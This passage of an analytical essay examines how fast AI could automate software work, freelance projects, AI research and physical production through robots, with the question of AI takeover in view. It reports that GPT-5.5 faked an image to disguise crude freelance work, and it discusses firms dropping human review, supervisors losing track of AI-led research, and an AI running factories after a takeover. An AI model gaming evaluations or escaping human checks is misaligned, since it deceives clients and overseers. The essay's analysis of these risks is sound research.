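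Developers often try a new tool when they are already busy, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Using the earlier year also reduced the risk that the comparison group was quietly using AI too. After developers had adopted all three kinds of tool, their output changed as follows:

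| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for extra reviewing.

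Their model shows how tight this limit can be. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more work from the stage before. If the amount of human effort at that stage stays the same, then with an elasticity of 0.25 even an unlimited supply of incoming work cannot multiply its output by more than

1 ÷ ∛(1 − θ).

When θ is 0.5, the limit is 1.26, so infinite code would raise output by 26%. When θ is 0.9, output could slightly more than double. The limit applies only while people, rather than AI, do the later work. Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should look at where people spend too much time and see how AI could help.

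The extra software had little effect on consumers. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. These apps may have been bad, or people may need longer to discover them.

The study covers public projects and public marketplaces, so it misses software that companies write for themselves. That could be a serious omission, since 32% of respondents in McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents.

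The human reviewers who limit output also stop bad changes. The obvious way for a company to get more from its agents is to let them approve their own work. It could also keep its reviewers but give each of them so many changes that they stop reading carefully. Either would raise output and give AI more control, though only the first might show up as a change in the company's rules. Slow growth in output is partly reassuring because it suggests that many people are still checking, but it also gives firms a reason to stop checking.

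### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, such as floor plans, animated adverts, web apps and audio editing. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

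*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Allen's figure of 41% of individuals using generative AI at work is from the following month. AI was therefore already helping people with many tasks at a time when it completed almost none of the test's projects.

The best score has risen quickly. It was 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and 41.3%, or 99 projects, on 10 November, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the higher score, and the next best model managed 21.3%. The Center for AI Safety describes the score as doubling every three months, but it could double only once more before reaching 100%.

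Some of the improvement up to July came from a better setup for the AI agents. The testers gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours and a second AI to criticise its drafts. They capped spending on Fable 5, July's best model, at $150 per project. The median project had cost its client $200, so using the AI for a typical project might not have saved the client much.

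The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, but it passed too many projects. They had set it up to match human verdicts on older models, yet it passed 17.9% of the newer GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the model in the right software to notice. Until AI can make such checks reliably, firms that remove human checks will accept a lot of bad work.

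A high score on the freelance projects would not mean that AI could do the same share of remote jobs, because the projects come with clear instructions and leave out client conversations and work that continues for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could replace whole digital professions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2, the leader on the freelance projects.

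AI's current limits may not last, because the scores have risen quickly. Adoption changes more slowly. Between the end of 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the freelance projects rose several-fold, while the share of US firms using AI rose by four percentage points.

### AI companies automating themselves

AI companies report far more automation than other firms do. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic added a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It estimated that this share rose from under 1% in February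 to 26% in August.

Cotra predicted a gap like this. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that most of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere are weak in the AI industry. AI research is not a heavily regulated consumer service, the industry's staff like new technology, and the companies are already trying hard to automate their own research. She expects chip designers to do the same.

She also argues that the last step would be quick. If AI needs several more years before it can run every part of its own production, the industry will spend those years automating with weaker systems. Companies will already have reorganised their work around AI by the time a fully capable system arrives, so they can replace the old system with the new one. Similarly, AT&T's customers had to learn to dial only once, even though the company kept improving its switches.

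The programming study provides some support for this, since the effect of AI tools rose around the release of major new models. Developers who already use an agent seem to benefit quickly when it improves. McKinsey's respondents at technology companies were also much more likely than those in other industries to report scaling agents in software engineering.

The companies' own figures are weaker support than they look. In Demirer's study, lines of code rose more than any other measure, to 17 times the previous level, while releases rose by less than a third. An AI that writes 80% of a company's code may therefore do much less than 80% of the work, since people may still decide what to build and whether it is good enough. How much research Claude "leads" is a more relevant measure, but Anthropic defined it and used its own models to rate the work. The overgenerous judge of freelance projects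 is a good reason for people outside the company to check Anthropic's ratings, though it does not show that they are too high.

The contrast is also partly due to the kind of work involved, since Anthropic's researchers work almost entirely on computers, whereas the average American firm might be a restaurant or a roofing company. Comparing them with software teams at banks or retailers would be fairer, and the gap would probably be smaller.

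Cotra's claim covers the whole AI production chain, including chip factories and power stations. Her expectation of early automation looks reasonable for AI research but is largely untested for the physical industries that supply it. In the McKinsey survey, respondents in advanced manufacturing, a category that includes semiconductor firms, reported using agents in production and supply chains. Those agents may schedule machines or order parts, which would still leave the repairs to people. Cotra also argues that AI companies could buy suppliers that automate too slowly. That might work for a maker of cooling pumps, but a national electricity grid is regulated and much harder to buy.

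Automating AI research alone could matter a great deal for question (b), whether AI could take power that people cannot recover. If AI led most of the work on its own successors, the few hundred people supervising it might be the only ones able to notice that something was wrong. They could lose track of what it was doing while four-fifths of American firms still told the Census Bureau that they did not use AI.

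## How fast robots and driverless vehicles are spreading

Even if AI led all the research at an AI company, people would still have to mine quartz, fit spare parts and mend power lines. Robots are spreading much more slowly than chatbots, and most robots in use today could not do any of those jobs.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the main count of industrial robots each year. For IFR, an industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable "manipulator" that moves in at least three axes. That covers the arms that weld car bodies, but not driverless cars, drones or mining trucks. IFR counts machines that move goods around warehouses separately, as professional service robots.

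In the table below, the factory figures come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and the service-robot figures from IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026). The number of driverless taxis that Waymo, a sister company of Google, has on the road comes from DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026), and the number of rides comes from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The humanoid-robot figure is only a rough estimate that Cotra offered in her debate with Lee.

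| Machines | Number | Date | What the number counts | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | End of 2025 | Estimated machines in factories | 9% in a year |
| New industrial robots | Over 600,000 | 2025 | Installations | 11% in a year |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | 2025 | Shipments | 24% in a year |
| Of these, robots for transport and logistics, including warehouses | 117,000 | 2025 | Shipments | – |
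| Waymo's driverless taxis | 4,000 | October 2026 | Vehicles in the fleet | From 3,000 in February |
| Waymo's paid rides | Over 500,000 a week | 2026 | Rides | From 50,000 in May 2024 |
| Humanoid robots | Thousands or tens of thousands | 2026 | Units made, whether or not they do useful work | – |

Only the ride counts measure work that machines have done, since a shipped robot may still be in a crate or a laboratory. IFR gets its data from nearly all the companies that supply industrial robots, directly or through national associations, but it estimates the number of robots in use.

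By that estimate, the number of robots in use rose 9% to 5 million, an increase of about 410,000. Factories installed more than 600,000, so around 190,000 must have gone out of service. Nearly a third of the new robots only made up for these losses.

The number of industrial robots in use has more than doubled in seven years. IFR expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations rise steadily between those years, the world will have fewer than 8 million industrial robots at the end of 2029, even if none wear out. Lee's estimate of how many robots AI might need starts at 100 million, all able to do most of what a person can. IFR's forecast assumes that companies keep buying robots for the usual reasons, such as labour shortages, so it is a poor guide to a world in which AI runs the factories.

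### Where the robots are

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world's total and nine times as many as the United States. China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together accounted for about 80% of installations worldwide.

China also accounted for nearly all the growth in installations in 2025. It had installed 295,000 of the world's 542,000 new factory robots in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Both totals rose by about 60,000 in 2025, so installations in the rest of the world hardly changed. They rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan. In the European Union they fell by 11%, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

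These robots do a narrow range of work. In China, the electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Together they account for 72% of the robots installed in China that year. Electronics factories are part of the AI production chain, but none of the three industries digs mines, runs power stations or repairs cables.

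A single industry can also quickly change how many robots a country installs. Brazil installed 38% more robots in 2025 because its car industry more than tripled its purchases, and IFR thinks investment by Chinese carmakers was the most likely reason. Growth like this comes from a few companies building car plants rather than from robots becoming able to do new jobs.

China has the most robots but not the most per worker. IFR counts 1,220 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea, 449 in Germany, 446 in Japan and 166 in China. If China had as many robots per worker as South Korea, it would have about 15 million industrial robots, three times as many as the whole world has now. So the number of robots could grow a lot with just the kinds that companies already know how to use.

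South Korea also gives reason to doubt that growth will end in factories without people. It still has about eight manufacturing workers for each robot, and its yearly installations have stayed at around 31,000 since 2019. Demand there depends heavily on when carmakers build new plants, and IFR thinks it may pick up in 2027. But the flat installation figures suggest that factories run out of jobs suited to ordinary industrial robots long before those robots replace all the workers.

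### Waymo's seventeen years

Driverless taxis are the best example so far of robots working in public among people not trained to deal with them. Google began its self-driving car project in January 2009 and made it a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. Waymo opened its fully driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, eleven years after the project started.

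Growth was slow for several years after that and then very fast. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, about 450,000 by December 2025 and over 500,000 in 2026. Weekly rides grew tenfold in roughly two years, doubling about every seven months.

Software caused most of the early delay, since cars with good steering and brakes already existed. Lee recalled that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That turned out to be very hard to predict. A car that faced 1,000 situations a day would get ten wrong every day at 99%, but only one every ten days at 99.99%.

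Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The sample is large, but Waymo compiles these figures itself, and they cover only five cities.

Waymo's software is good, but its service can't spread as fast as software because the company has to send cars with human drivers into each new city to map it and run tests before offering rides. It plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Within the United States, the fleet is concentrated in a few areas. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Those three areas have about two-thirds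 of the fleet, while Denver and San Antonio have only dozens of cars each.

Waymo reportedly plans to grow much faster, using some of the $5 billion it recently borrowed to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's report. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo took eight months to go from 3,000 cars to 4,000, and would have to add another 4,000 in about ten weeks to meet the interim target. Missing it would not mean much by itself, since the cars could be delivered late, but plans like this are weaker evidence of growth than cars on the road.

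Waymo had a major advantage over humanoid robot companies because it could buy vehicles and fit them with its computers and sensors. Established carmakers already know how to make those vehicles cheap and durable. Humanoid robot companies have to develop the body and the software together, and humanoid bodies haven't been mass-produced for a century as cars have.

### The people who look after driverless cars

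Waymo's cars can request advice from "remote assistance" staff in confusing situations, such as an unusual road closure. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not steer, and the car can reject their suggestions. About 70 of them were on duty at any one time in February 2026, when the company had 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. Covering 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week.

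It is hard to find out how much the cars rely on this help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes an investigation of seven American companies that develop driverless vehicles. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff step in.

Waymo's own figures put an upper limit on how much remote help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and in the same period the cars gave more than 400,000 rides. Even if the staff were busy every minute, each ride would get less than two minutes of help on average. The cars drive about ten miles per ride, so people in an office can't secretly be doing most of the driving. The figures don't show how dangerous it would be if nobody responded when a car needed help.

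Remote staff can also cause errors. American accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. At Tesla, remote staff can both advise a robotaxi and drive it themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

Most of the human work behind Waymo's driverless cars is physical. Waymo had over 3,800 cars by September 2026, and Jalopnik describes a network of depots with about 70 workers each. They park and charge the cars, collect their data, fix technical problems and clean up vomit. Just one depot in each of the 14 cities Waymo served at the time would mean nearly 1,000 workers, and the San Francisco area alone has several depots. Waymo (2026) says that it and its partners have created "thousands of roles", though some of these may be in building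 up the service rather than running it.

Some of the jobs that driverless cars still need people for are very small. Waymo's cars won't drive off if a passenger leaves a door slightly open, and they can't close it themselves. Jacobs reports in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that tow-truck drivers in Los Angeles get $22 to $24 to come and shut the door. Engineers could easily add a motor to the door, so this job will probably not last. But nobody designing a driverless car in 2009 would have considered door-closing a major problem, and a mine or a chip factory must contain many more tasks like it.

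Waymo has therefore saved less labour than the empty driver's seat suggests. Each car gives about 19 rides a day, which is probably enough work for two human drivers. Waymo has removed those drivers but has had to hire cleaners, mechanics, depot staff and remote assistants. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that people "are still rotating those tires" (Fortune, 2026).

These workers have much less power to stop the service than drivers would. The depot worker in Jalopnik's account got a week of training and earned $29 an hour from a contractor, so Waymo could replace him quickly. Similarly, an AI system could quickly replace the workers with earpieces whom Cotra and Lee discussed.

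However, having so few people can be a weakness in an emergency. When the power failed across San Francisco, dozens of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Jacobs reports that the cars sent so many requests for help at once that the remote staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Seventy people can look after 3,000 cars only if the cars need help at different times. An AI system that kept only enough human workers for a normal day could have the same problem after a takeover, because an attack or a fight over the power grid would break many things at once.

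### What humanoid robots can do

Humanoid robots would be much more useful than driverless taxis for replacing the workers AI depends on, because they could in principle use the tools and buildings that people already use. Cotra noted that companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of these robots, but accepted that they were "not very useful right now".

In factories, humanoid robots have to compete with simpler robots as well as with people. Lee thinks that for most tasks, a fixed arm and a person who brings it parts will work out better than a humanoid that fetches its own, because the arm is cheaper, easier to repair and longer-lasting. Humanoids will be worth buying only if they can do the person's share of the work for less than the person costs.

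The robot industry seems to regard the reliability and efficiency of humanoid robots as an open question. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) included "Humanoids to prove reliability and efficiency" in its list of trends for 2026, according to ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*.

Demonstrations are poor evidence because a person may be controlling the robot remotely. Sims reports in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Tesla's humanoids mingled with guests at an event in late 2024 and said they relied on human help. A video of a Tesla robot also went viral because the robot appeared to copy its operator taking off a headset and then fell over.

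Even when a robot in a video works without an operator, the company may have filmed twenty attempts and shown the best one. Cotra sees progress in general-purpose robotics in Google DeepMind videos where robots coped with slight disturbances, such as someone moving an object they were about to pick up. She would lengthen her forecast if the technology stopped improving. A success rate over many attempts in a building new to the robot would be better evidence than a video.

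The success rate would also have to be very high, because mistakes add up over a long job. If a robot gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a job of n steps with probability

pⁿ.

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time will finish it 90% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, so the ability to recover may matter more than the success rate on a single step.

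### The missing data on touch

People in robotics disagree about why humanoids are not more useful. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, argued in 2025 that the main thing missing is touch. Picking up an egg takes enough force to hold it but not enough to crush it, and people judge that force with many sensors in the skin of their hands. Clara Collier, Cotra and Lee's moderator, summarised his argument as being that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals a skilled hand uses, so they lack the data to train a robot to use them.

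This would be a serious problem for the method that produced today's AI. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written. Video is an incomplete record of physical work, since a video of someone threading a needle shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Researchers have published some touch recordings for robots to learn from, but no collection is nearly as large as the text and video used to train today's AI.

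Collier also gave the best reply, that a robot may not need to feel the way a person does. A camera cannot do everything a human eye can, so some companies added radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to their driverless cars. A robot hand could similarly combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared and other sensors. Robots could then collect their own data by practising. Waymo's cars show that a machine can do a human job well with very different senses, but they are weak evidence about robot hands, because a car has to avoid objects while a hand has to touch them.

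Lee himself also pointed out that if companies could make cheap, reliable robots with poor hands, people might redesign machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. This would work best in new factories. It would help much less in the crawl spaces and old mines where he expects people to remain essential, because somebody would have to rebuild those places first.

### Wear and repairs

Lee is at least as worried about robots breaking down. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two before its battery runs out, and needs repairs after a few days. A human body, given food and rest, can work for decades. If a motor in the robot's elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will make money using it, however clever its software is.

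Repairs also affect how many people AI would still depend on. Suppose there are 100 million robots, each breaks down once a week, and each repair takes a person two hours. The repairs would take 200 million hours a week, which is full-time work for 5 million people. If each robot broke down only once a year, fewer than 100,000 people could do the repairs. Making robots more reliable could therefore reduce AI's dependence on people more than making them more intelligent would.

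Robots might repair one another, but only once their hands are dexterous enough to mend parts such as an elbow joint. Breakdowns also matter less for a small AI population. Lee accepted that if AI needed only a thousand robot bodies, it could manage with ones that broke every week by repairing or replacing them.

Lee's real example is Starship, whose delivery robots are wheeled boxes that drive along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he went to see them deliver lunches at George Mason University in Virginia. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Lee says Starship has since become far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. As far as he knows, the hardware did not need any major breakthrough. He suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them,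 and that delivering lunch was not profitable enough to pay for much of this.

The best objection to using Starship as a guide, which Collier raised in the debate, is that delivering lunch is not worth much. Saving a few dollars per delivery cannot cover the cost of an expensive repair crew, but a robot that let AI companies get more chips might be valuable enough to justify a very good one. Lee admitted that he could not say exactly why Starship had not grown faster, so the example is better evidence that working robots can spread slowly than that repairs slow them down.

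### Better bodies or better software?

Cotra suspects that software is the bigger obstacle, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. If so, today's humanoid bodies could already do a lot of useful work with intelligent enough software. She expects the automation of physical skills to follow a similar pattern to that of desk work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, and later systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing together by training on a very broad range of examples.

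The comparison with cars is weaker than it appears, because a car has only a few controls and human drivers had shown for a century that its body was good enough. Nobody has shown that about a humanoid robot. Remote control, which makes demonstrations so misleading, could also be used to test whether a humanoid's body is good enough. If a skilled person operating the robot from another room can repair a pump, the body is good enough and the robot lacks the software. If the person can't, better software alone probably won't help. The test tends to slightly underestimate the body, because the operator may be clumsy without a sense of touch, and an AI system might learn to control an unfamiliar body better than a person can.

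To separate the explanations, Cotra also suggested asking whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls as companies make more of something. If no one could build one at any price, it requires a new invention, and the timing of that is much harder to predict. She did not claim to know the answer.

The dispute affects how much warning people would get. If Lee is right, robots will become useful gradually, as joints last longer and repairs get cheaper, and robot buyers will notice. If Cotra is right, an AI company could develop much better control software in private and then install it on every compatible existing robot. The same robots might be able to do many more jobs the next day.

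## How fast robots could multiply if AI ran the factories

Better software would make existing robots more useful without increasing their number. Companies had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, but Lee thinks AI might need at least 100 million capable robots to operate without people. The time needed to close that gap depends largely on whether robots can help build more robots.

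*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought analysis by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how robot factories could speed up physical production by building more and better robot factories. Forethought expects this to start later and go more slowly than a rapid improvement in AI software. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained it, but will need years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting one. The pace matters for takeover because, according to Forethought, many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity involve new physical infrastructure under AI control.

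The analysis describes three stages. People first work under AI direction, then robots run and build the factories by themselves, and finally machines become very small.

### People under AI direction

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, much as it would through the earpieces Cotra and Lee discussed. AI could also reorganise whole factories.

Forethought estimates that output might rise about tenfold. Better instructions could make the average worker about twice as productive, better management could make the average firm three times as productive, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these would multiply output by 12. According to *The industrial explosion*, a forum summary of the analysis, the gain would come "within a few years".

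This looks optimistic because multiplying the gains assumes they are separate, but a well-run firm is productive partly because its staff work well. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates a much smaller gain from better management in *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* (2026). In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. By contrast, a commenter on *The industrial explosion*, a repost of the Forethought piece, relayed the criticism that AI direction could achieve more than Forethought assumes if the best workers are many times better than average, rather than up to twice as good.

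Even good workers cannot get ten times as much electricity out of existing power stations. According to figures in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, American utilities already run at about 73% of capacity, so running at full capacity would produce only about 37% more. A tenfold rise in output would require many new power stations, which take longer to build than workers take to train.

### How long would the first doubling take?

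The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, but the robot hardware were no better than today's.

One way is to compare the value of factories with what they produce. In 2022 American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines, and produced $2.6 trillion of value. (The post says billions, but it must mean trillions, since Binder uses data from the same government agency and puts all private physical capital in the US at about $27 trillion.) If manufacturers made nothing but new capital, matching what they already had would take

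5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This leaves out the time it takes to build complex factories, often more than a year, and the cost of labour. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, so robots would have to replace a lot of labour. Forethought considers the building time a minor problem, because a determined effort can complete very ambitious factories in less than a year, and it expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour. It adds that AI might manage the factories much better than people do, which might cut the time by a factor of two to four, and arrives at an estimate of a year or less.

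The division also leaves out compounding and wear. The doubling would take 1.4 years if new factories started producing immediately, and 1.8 years if a tenth of the capital also wore out each year. Two years is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the cut from two years to one is based on a guess about how well AI would manage factories.

The other estimate treats a robot as an investment. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth

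$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year.

If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months and could then pay for a second one.

The main problem with this is that the $100,000 includes only a small payment towards the factory, because the factory's owner spreads the cost over many years of production. Robots that doubled quickly would need new factories, and would have to pay for them before the next doubling. Suppose that $30,000 of a robot's price goes towards factories whose owners spread the cost over ten years. If robots double every T years, that part of the cost grows by a factor of 10 ÷ T, and a robot has to earn

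$70,000 + ($30,000 × 10 ÷ T) = $240,000 × T.

Solving the equation gives T ≈ 1.3 years, so doubling takes about fifteen months instead of five. Building factories in a hurry would raise costs further. Forethought thinks these corrections bring the estimate to one or two years, and that free mental labour from AI would bring it back down to about one year. Forethought gives this method less weight than its other method.

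The first doubling might take about a year according to the main text, but "a few years" according to the appendix's conclusion. The appendix also cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which all doubled roughly every two years when demand was high. One to three years is a fairer summary of the evidence than one year.

Both estimates start from the day robots can do every physical job, so they leave out the years engineers might spend on better hands and longer-lasting joints before the first doubling. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, most forecasts of very fast progress in robotics assume AI will "solve robotics" without specifying what it has to solve.

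### An economy that copies itself

Manufacturing cannot double by itself, because factories need steel, electricity and roads. Binder's series tries to include all of these. It uses official input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, and the power company buys turbines. Binder adds data on the buildings and machines each industry needs and how fast they wear out. He then calculates the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it produced.

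*The AI industrial explosion, part 1* assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that a robot costs $30,000, and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Under these assumptions, the economy doubles in nine months if every plant runs without a break, and in 1.2 years at the pace plants could keep up in an emergency. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to 1.2 and 2.2 years. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive changes the results little, because robots and computing are only a small part of what the economy has to copy.

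These figures apply to an economy that consists mostly of mines, machine shops and building sites. The American economy mainly produces consumer goods and services, so it would have to change first. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation began, and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. If he is right, AI systems might have plenty of robots several years before they had enough power stations.

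Different production methods could speed this up. Automated firms would not need offices, personnel departments or cabs for drivers. They might also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers but less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one. That trade would become worthwhile if cheap robots replaced expensive workers. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates that changes like these would bring the doubling time to four to eight months.

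In a forum post about Forethought's 2026 podcast interview with Binder, one critic objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is right, because Binder calculates what machines could do if somebody wanted to reinvest nearly everything. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day, and another replied that countries in an arms race would always want more. Economic growth might be much slower if the buyers were ordinary consumers than if they were rival governments or an AI system trying to become independent of people.

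### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. The time it takes depends on how long the first doubling lasts and whether later ones get shorter.

The time it takes for the number of robots to double might get shorter, because companies usually make things more cheaply as they gain experience. If robots cost half as much to make, the same resources would produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Forethought found no reliable data on how experience lowers the cost of robots, but evidence from related industries suggests that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If robots followed the pattern of the economy as a whole, the number would double three times first.

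| Pace | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Six years each, as recently | 60 years |
| Two years each | 20 years |
| One year each | 10 years |
| One year at first, twice as fast after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| One year at first, twice as fast after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| One year at first, twice as fast after every doubling | 2 years |

For the 5.4-year figure, three doublings take a year each, three take six months, three take three months and the last takes six and a half weeks:

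(3 × 1) + (3 × ½) + (3 × ¼) + ⅛ ≈ 5.4.

Nobody builds large factories in six and a half weeks. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, a famously quick project, took 168 days to build. But even if every doubling took at least six months, the total would rise only from 5.4 to 6.5 years. The length of the first doubling matters much more. If it took two years and the rest sped up in the same way, the total would be almost eleven years.

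The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that only robots can make robots. People and ordinary machines already make them, and could make far more if they switched from making other products.

### Factories in the Second World War

Governments did something like this in the Second World War. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compare how fast output grew before and after sudden increases in demand. The last column below converts their growth rates into doubling times.

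| Product | Output compared with the year before, before the increase in demand | After it | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
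| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

The wartime increases were possible because the factories already existed. Car makers switched to military vehicles, governments used their authority to redirect whole industries, and money was not a constraint. Progress took longer where there was hardly any industry to convert. The United States, for example, needed four years to build up synthetic rubber production, even with enormous government funding.

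During the war, people doubled the output of complicated machines in less than a year, so Forethought's estimate is not absurd. But the factories were making tanks and planes, which do not build more factories. A country can also convert each car plant only once. After every suitable plant had switched to making robots, further growth would require new plants and more steel and electricity. The wartime record is therefore good evidence about only the first few doublings of robot production, and poor evidence by the tenth.

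Denain and Rivière apply these growth rates to a hypothetical breakthrough at the end of 2027 that makes robots extremely useful. They assume that humans, not superhuman AI systems, manage the expansion. At the wartime rates, companies would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Their check on factories and parts gives lower numbers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. In AI 2027, by comparison, factories planned by superhuman AI make a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

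The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each. Manufacturers can expand production, since reducers require much less precision than computer chips, but building new capacity takes time.

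Staffing the factories would be easier. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total. If companies made 10 million in 2031 and doubled production every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2034, less than seven years after the breakthrough. Factories built by people could make most of those robots.

### Materials, chips and permits

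There would probably be enough raw materials to build the first 100 million robots. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 trillion, about a ninth of the value of private physical capital in the United States today. Shortages become more likely if the whole economy keeps doubling.

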